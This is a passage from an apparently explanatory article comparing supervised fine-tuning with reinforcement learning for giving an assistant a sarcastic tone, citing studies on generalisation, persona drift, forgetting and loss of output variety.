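| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL also did better when only the appearance changed. After training on New York routes, the RL model's score on routes in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, while the SFT model's fell to 11.1%.

The slogan leaves out how much help the RL models had. They could make several attempts at a problem, and a checking program reported what was wrong after each one. RL raised the card-game score under the new rule by 6 points with up to ten attempts, but by only 0.5 points with one. RL also depended on the earlier SFT. When Chu and colleagues ran RL directly on the base model, every run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer. RL couldn't fix a model that had been through far too much SFT either.

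### Better examples close the gap

The SFT model probably kept giving compass directions, since its navigation score was only 1.3%. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this kind of explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In one test, the prompt told the model to move with the numbers 1 to 4, but the scoring program still accepted only "up", "down", "left" and "right". The SFT models scored about as well as on ordinary Sokoban puzzles, which shows that they had learned the puzzle but ignored the instructions, which had never changed during training.

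Lin and colleagues then varied the instructions, so that each Sokoban example used four random words for the directions and explained what they meant. Models trained on these examples handled unfamiliar commands much better and remained good at the original puzzle. To solve harder puzzles, the models also needed examples with worked reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on these tasks. However, RL still contributed to the result, because the worked reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL.

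The sarcastic assistant could fail in the same way. If no training prompt mentions tone, SFT gives the model no practice in following requests about tone, so a user who writes "please just answer seriously" may get another joke. The developer could add requests for different tones to some of the prompts and pair them with replies that follow those requests. This extrapolates from results on puzzles, and Lin and colleagues say that open-ended and creative writing still need testing.

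SFT can also appear to generalise badly if training stops too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions and tested them on other skills. After one pass through the examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was worse at following instructions and giving open-ended answers than before training. After eight passes it was better at both than before training, with its IFEval score up from 64.2% to 68.9%.

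The quality of the examples also made a large difference. A dataset with poorer solutions lowered the same model's IFEval score to 52.8%. The model scored highest, at 71.7%, when trained on the original examples with the long reasoning removed and only a short explanation left. Training on that version also produced the best open-ended answers, according to a reward model. Of the four datasets, it is the closest to one made up of short, dry replies. Ren and colleagues compared kinds of SFT, so their results show that SFT can generalise but not that it does so as well as RL.

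In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared RL and SFT directly, with more equal data. Training Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics with RL raised its average score on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. RL used eight responses per problem, whereas a typical SFT dataset has one. SFT on one correct response per problem did worse than RL on the twelve tests, but SFT on as many correct responses as RL had produced, about 39,000, came close. Adding about 98,000 incorrect responses brought SFT roughly level with RL. Hou and colleagues believe the larger datasets helped because they included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem.

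The best SFT model beat the RL model, but 90% of its training examples came from the RL model and the other 10% from a larger model. The experiment shows that SFT can transfer what a model learned through RL. A developer would still have to run RL first to get most of the data.

Some apparent failures to generalise may be failures of format. After SFT on the larger model's responses alone, Qwen scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing among ten options would score about 10%. The model was probably writing its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise, so it may still have had the knowledge the test measures.

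### Does a trained tone hold?

A style generalises well if the model keeps it on new topics and through long conversations, and drops it when a user asks. No published study seems to compare SFT with RL on all three, and the closest evidence is about long conversations.

A tone that comes only from a prompt tends to fade. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave three commercial models a sarcastic or a cold persona and followed them for 100 turns. The sarcastic persona became less adversarial, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models, and the cold persona became warmer in all three. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites findings that Llama 2 70B drifted from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself, and that drift is particularly likely in conversations with vulnerable users. Some drift is desirable, since the sarcasm developer would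 want the jokes to stop if a conversation turned from traffic to a divorce.

Fine-tuning seems to reduce drift, though the evidence is weak. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated speakers in civic debates and measured how recognisable each one remained. The average change between early and late turns was 0.128 for models that were only prompted and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning reduced the drift in 12 of 18 comparisons, but if it had no effect, a result at least that good would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

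Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make the best case for RL in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to play a therapy patient, a student or a conversation partner. They wanted to fix problems such as a simulated patient with depression, who might turn cheerful after a single exchange. A language model judged whether each line fitted the persona, the earlier lines or the answers to questions about the character, and PPO used these judgements as rewards. This reduced inconsistency by more than 55%, and Abdulhai and colleagues report that it worked significantly better than SFT.

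But the reported score, the share of lines that fit the persona, was also one of the training rewards, which gives RL an advantage. The test conversations were new but used existing personas. The persona description also stayed in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether RL makes a tone the default. A line can also fail the test by contradicting a fact about the character's life, even if its tone is right.

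Developers who want to reward a steady tone have little ready-made data. According to *ConvoDrift* (2026), most preference datasets don't label style or record how it changes over a conversation. A judge trained on single replies can't learn to penalise habits that become tiresome with repetition, such as joking in every reply.

Maiya and colleagues counted it as a success when their sarcastic model stayed in character despite being told not to role-play. That is reasonable if the user is trying to break the persona, but a user who is tired of the jokes wants the model to stop. The developer should therefore also run a separate test with sincere requests for a plain answer and count how often the assistant complies.

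### Which method forgets less?

Training on a new task can damage abilities a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, the sarcastic assistant might get worse at writing spreadsheet formulas or comforting people.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for each method to compare SFT and RL models that were equally good at the new task. The RL models kept nearly all of their performance on six unrelated tests of skills such as general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. The SFT models lost much more, especially after training on mathematics. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

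Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a task usually has many good solutions, and RL tends to find one close to where the model started because it learns from responses the model already writes. SFT moves the model towards the examples, however far away they are. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the model had to label each image with a digit, and any even digit was a correct label for an even number. SFT had to copy one arbitrary choice of labels, while RL could keep whichever correct ones the model already favoured.

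In that experiment, the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71%. The choice of method affected forgetting only by changing this divergence. When SFT used the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs, it forgot less than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL.

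Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether RL forgets less because it learns from bad responses as well as good ones, but that doesn't seem to be the reason. A method that sampled from the current model and reinforced only its correct answers forgot roughly as little as GRPO. A method related to DPO that used good and bad responses from outside the model behaved like SFT. This suggests that a developer with a small budget could use repeated rounds of rejection sampling instead of full RL. The assistant's own sarcastic replies would probably be closer to its usual writing than replies written by a comedian.

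These experiments used pass-or-fail rewards, but a judge of style usually gives graded scores. In the traffic complaint example, 70% of replies were plain before training, 25% were mildly sarcastic and 5% were cruel. If the judge passes anything sarcastic, the policy closest to the starting model that always passes keeps the mild and cruel replies in their original ratio of five to one, so 83% are mild and 17% are cruel. If the judge scores cruel replies highest and there is no KL penalty, the optimum is 100% cruel. The KL divergence from the starting model is 1.2 in the first case and 3.0 in the second. Graded scores can therefore keep moving the model away from its starting point long after its replies are sarcastic enough.

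A new default tone changes almost every reply by design, so the trained model must move some distance from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues say the link between this distance and forgetting has not been tested in the largest models or in more varied kinds of writing.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, tested models on the card game during SFT and then RL. Under the new rule, the Llama model's score peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end and recovered to 15.4% after RL. The Qwen model's score fell from 19.7% to 17.1%, then returned to 19.7%. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly restores what SFT has damaged, and can't do so fully if SFT has gone too far. They also recovered 70% to 80% of the performance without RL by partly undoing the changes to the first quarter of the model's layers.

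The percentages are consistent with a test of 234 problems. If so, Qwen's recovery amounts to six problems, and most of the evidence comes from Llama. The decline that Jin and colleagues call forgetting is closer to a failure to generalise, because it was measured on a variant of the game the models were learning.

Their early peak is also the opposite of the early dip that Ren and colleagues found. The most likely reason for the difference is that Ren and colleagues used long worked solutions, which took several passes to learn. Sarcastic replies are short, so a model may learn them quickly and then start to lose other abilities. The developer can check this by saving versions of the model throughout SFT and testing each on ordinary tasks.

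### How much variety survives?

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared an SFT model with one given further training with RL from human feedback. Both were built on the seven-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, and GPT-4 judged the results. The RL model did better on both familiar and new kinds of prompts. But its score fell about as much as the SFT model's when the test moved from Reddit posts to news articles. RL generalised clearly better only on the hardest change, to instructions with several steps.

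To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RL model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, and its summaries of different posts were somewhat more alike. Strengthening the KL penalty reduced variety further, even though the penalty is meant to keep the RL model close to the more varied SFT model. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of LLM-Generated Texts*, found a similar trade-off with the same LLaMA model. After RL, its answers were better and more detailed, but also longer, more repetitive and less varied.

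Kirk and colleagues didn't measure the base model's variety, so their results don't show how much of it SFT had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked variety from the base model onwards in three lines of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. On 15 tasks, they measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

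| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The SFT examples for Think came from two teacher models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Instruct started from the Think model after SFT and regained some of the lost variety. Narrow examples therefore seem to cause much of the loss, although retraining a model that has already lost variety may have effects of its own.

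RL-Zero's results on stories suggest that its 93% is not strong evidence for RL. No reward applied to creative writing, so its stories kept almost all of the base model's variety but were no better than the base model's. Think and Instruct beat the base model's stories more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. RL can reduce variety sharply where its reward does apply. On one set of school mathematics problems, the RL stage removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct. A reward for sarcasm would apply to nearly every reply, so it could reduce variety in most of what the model writes.

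Counting only distinct phrases can make a model seem more inventive even when its responses have become more alike in meaning. On the story prompts, Think ended up telling much the same story in different words. Its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirmed across several model families that SFT makes a model's writing less varied. They attribute this to the model neglecting rare patterns in the examples and forgetting some of what it knew before. Their alternative loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well and discourages it from becoming overconfident. This increased variety while keeping quality high. Zhu and colleagues' modified SFT does nearly the opposite by giving less weight to improbable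 tokens. If only a few of the sarcastic examples are deadpan, Klypa and Cherednichenko's loss looks like the better choice, but nobody has tried either method on tone.

### Why the assistant may end up with one joke

*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions a familiar complaint that ChatGPT seemed able to produce only a handful of jokes. The formula for the RL optimum shows how the sarcastic assistant could become similarly repetitive.

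Suppose the model can produce ten dry jokes about traffic and initially uses each 10% of the time. The judge gives nine of them 0.80 and the one about the ring road 0.85, a difference that few readers would notice. The optimal policy uses the ring road joke 23% of the time at β = 0.05, 58% at β = 0.02 and 94% at β = 0.01. The reward doesn't penalise this repetition, because the judge scores each reply separately. The joke still scores 0.85 on its hundredth use, even though a commuter who complains to the model every morning will be tired of it within a week.

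SFT can lead to a similar result in a different way. If the comedy writers used the ring road joke in 40% of their replies about traffic and six other jokes in 10% each, a model trained with SFT would reproduce those shares. Developers then often set a low "temperature", which makes the model favour its most probable tokens. At 0.6, the setting in the Olmo experiments, the ring road joke would rise from 40% to 63%, assuming the first token of a reply determines which joke follows.

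One proposed remedy for RL's loss of variety is to divide each reward by the outcome's probability, so that common outcomes receive smaller rewards. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the resulting policy produces each outcome in proportion to its original reward. All ten jokes would then stay at about 10%. But the remedy relies on the judge's scores as much as ordinary RL does. With the flawed judge from the earlier example, the replies to the traffic complaint would be 6% plain, 39% mild and 56% cruel. The developer would also have to decide when two differently worded replies count as the same joke.

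It may be simpler to show the judge several of the assistant's replies at once and have it give lower scores to those that repeat a joke. The replies should answer different prompts, because a user is more likely to notice a joke repeated across topics than to ask the same question many times. Developers can also test for repetition after either kind of training by collecting one reply to each of a few hundred prompts, grouping the replies by joke and checking the size of the largest group.
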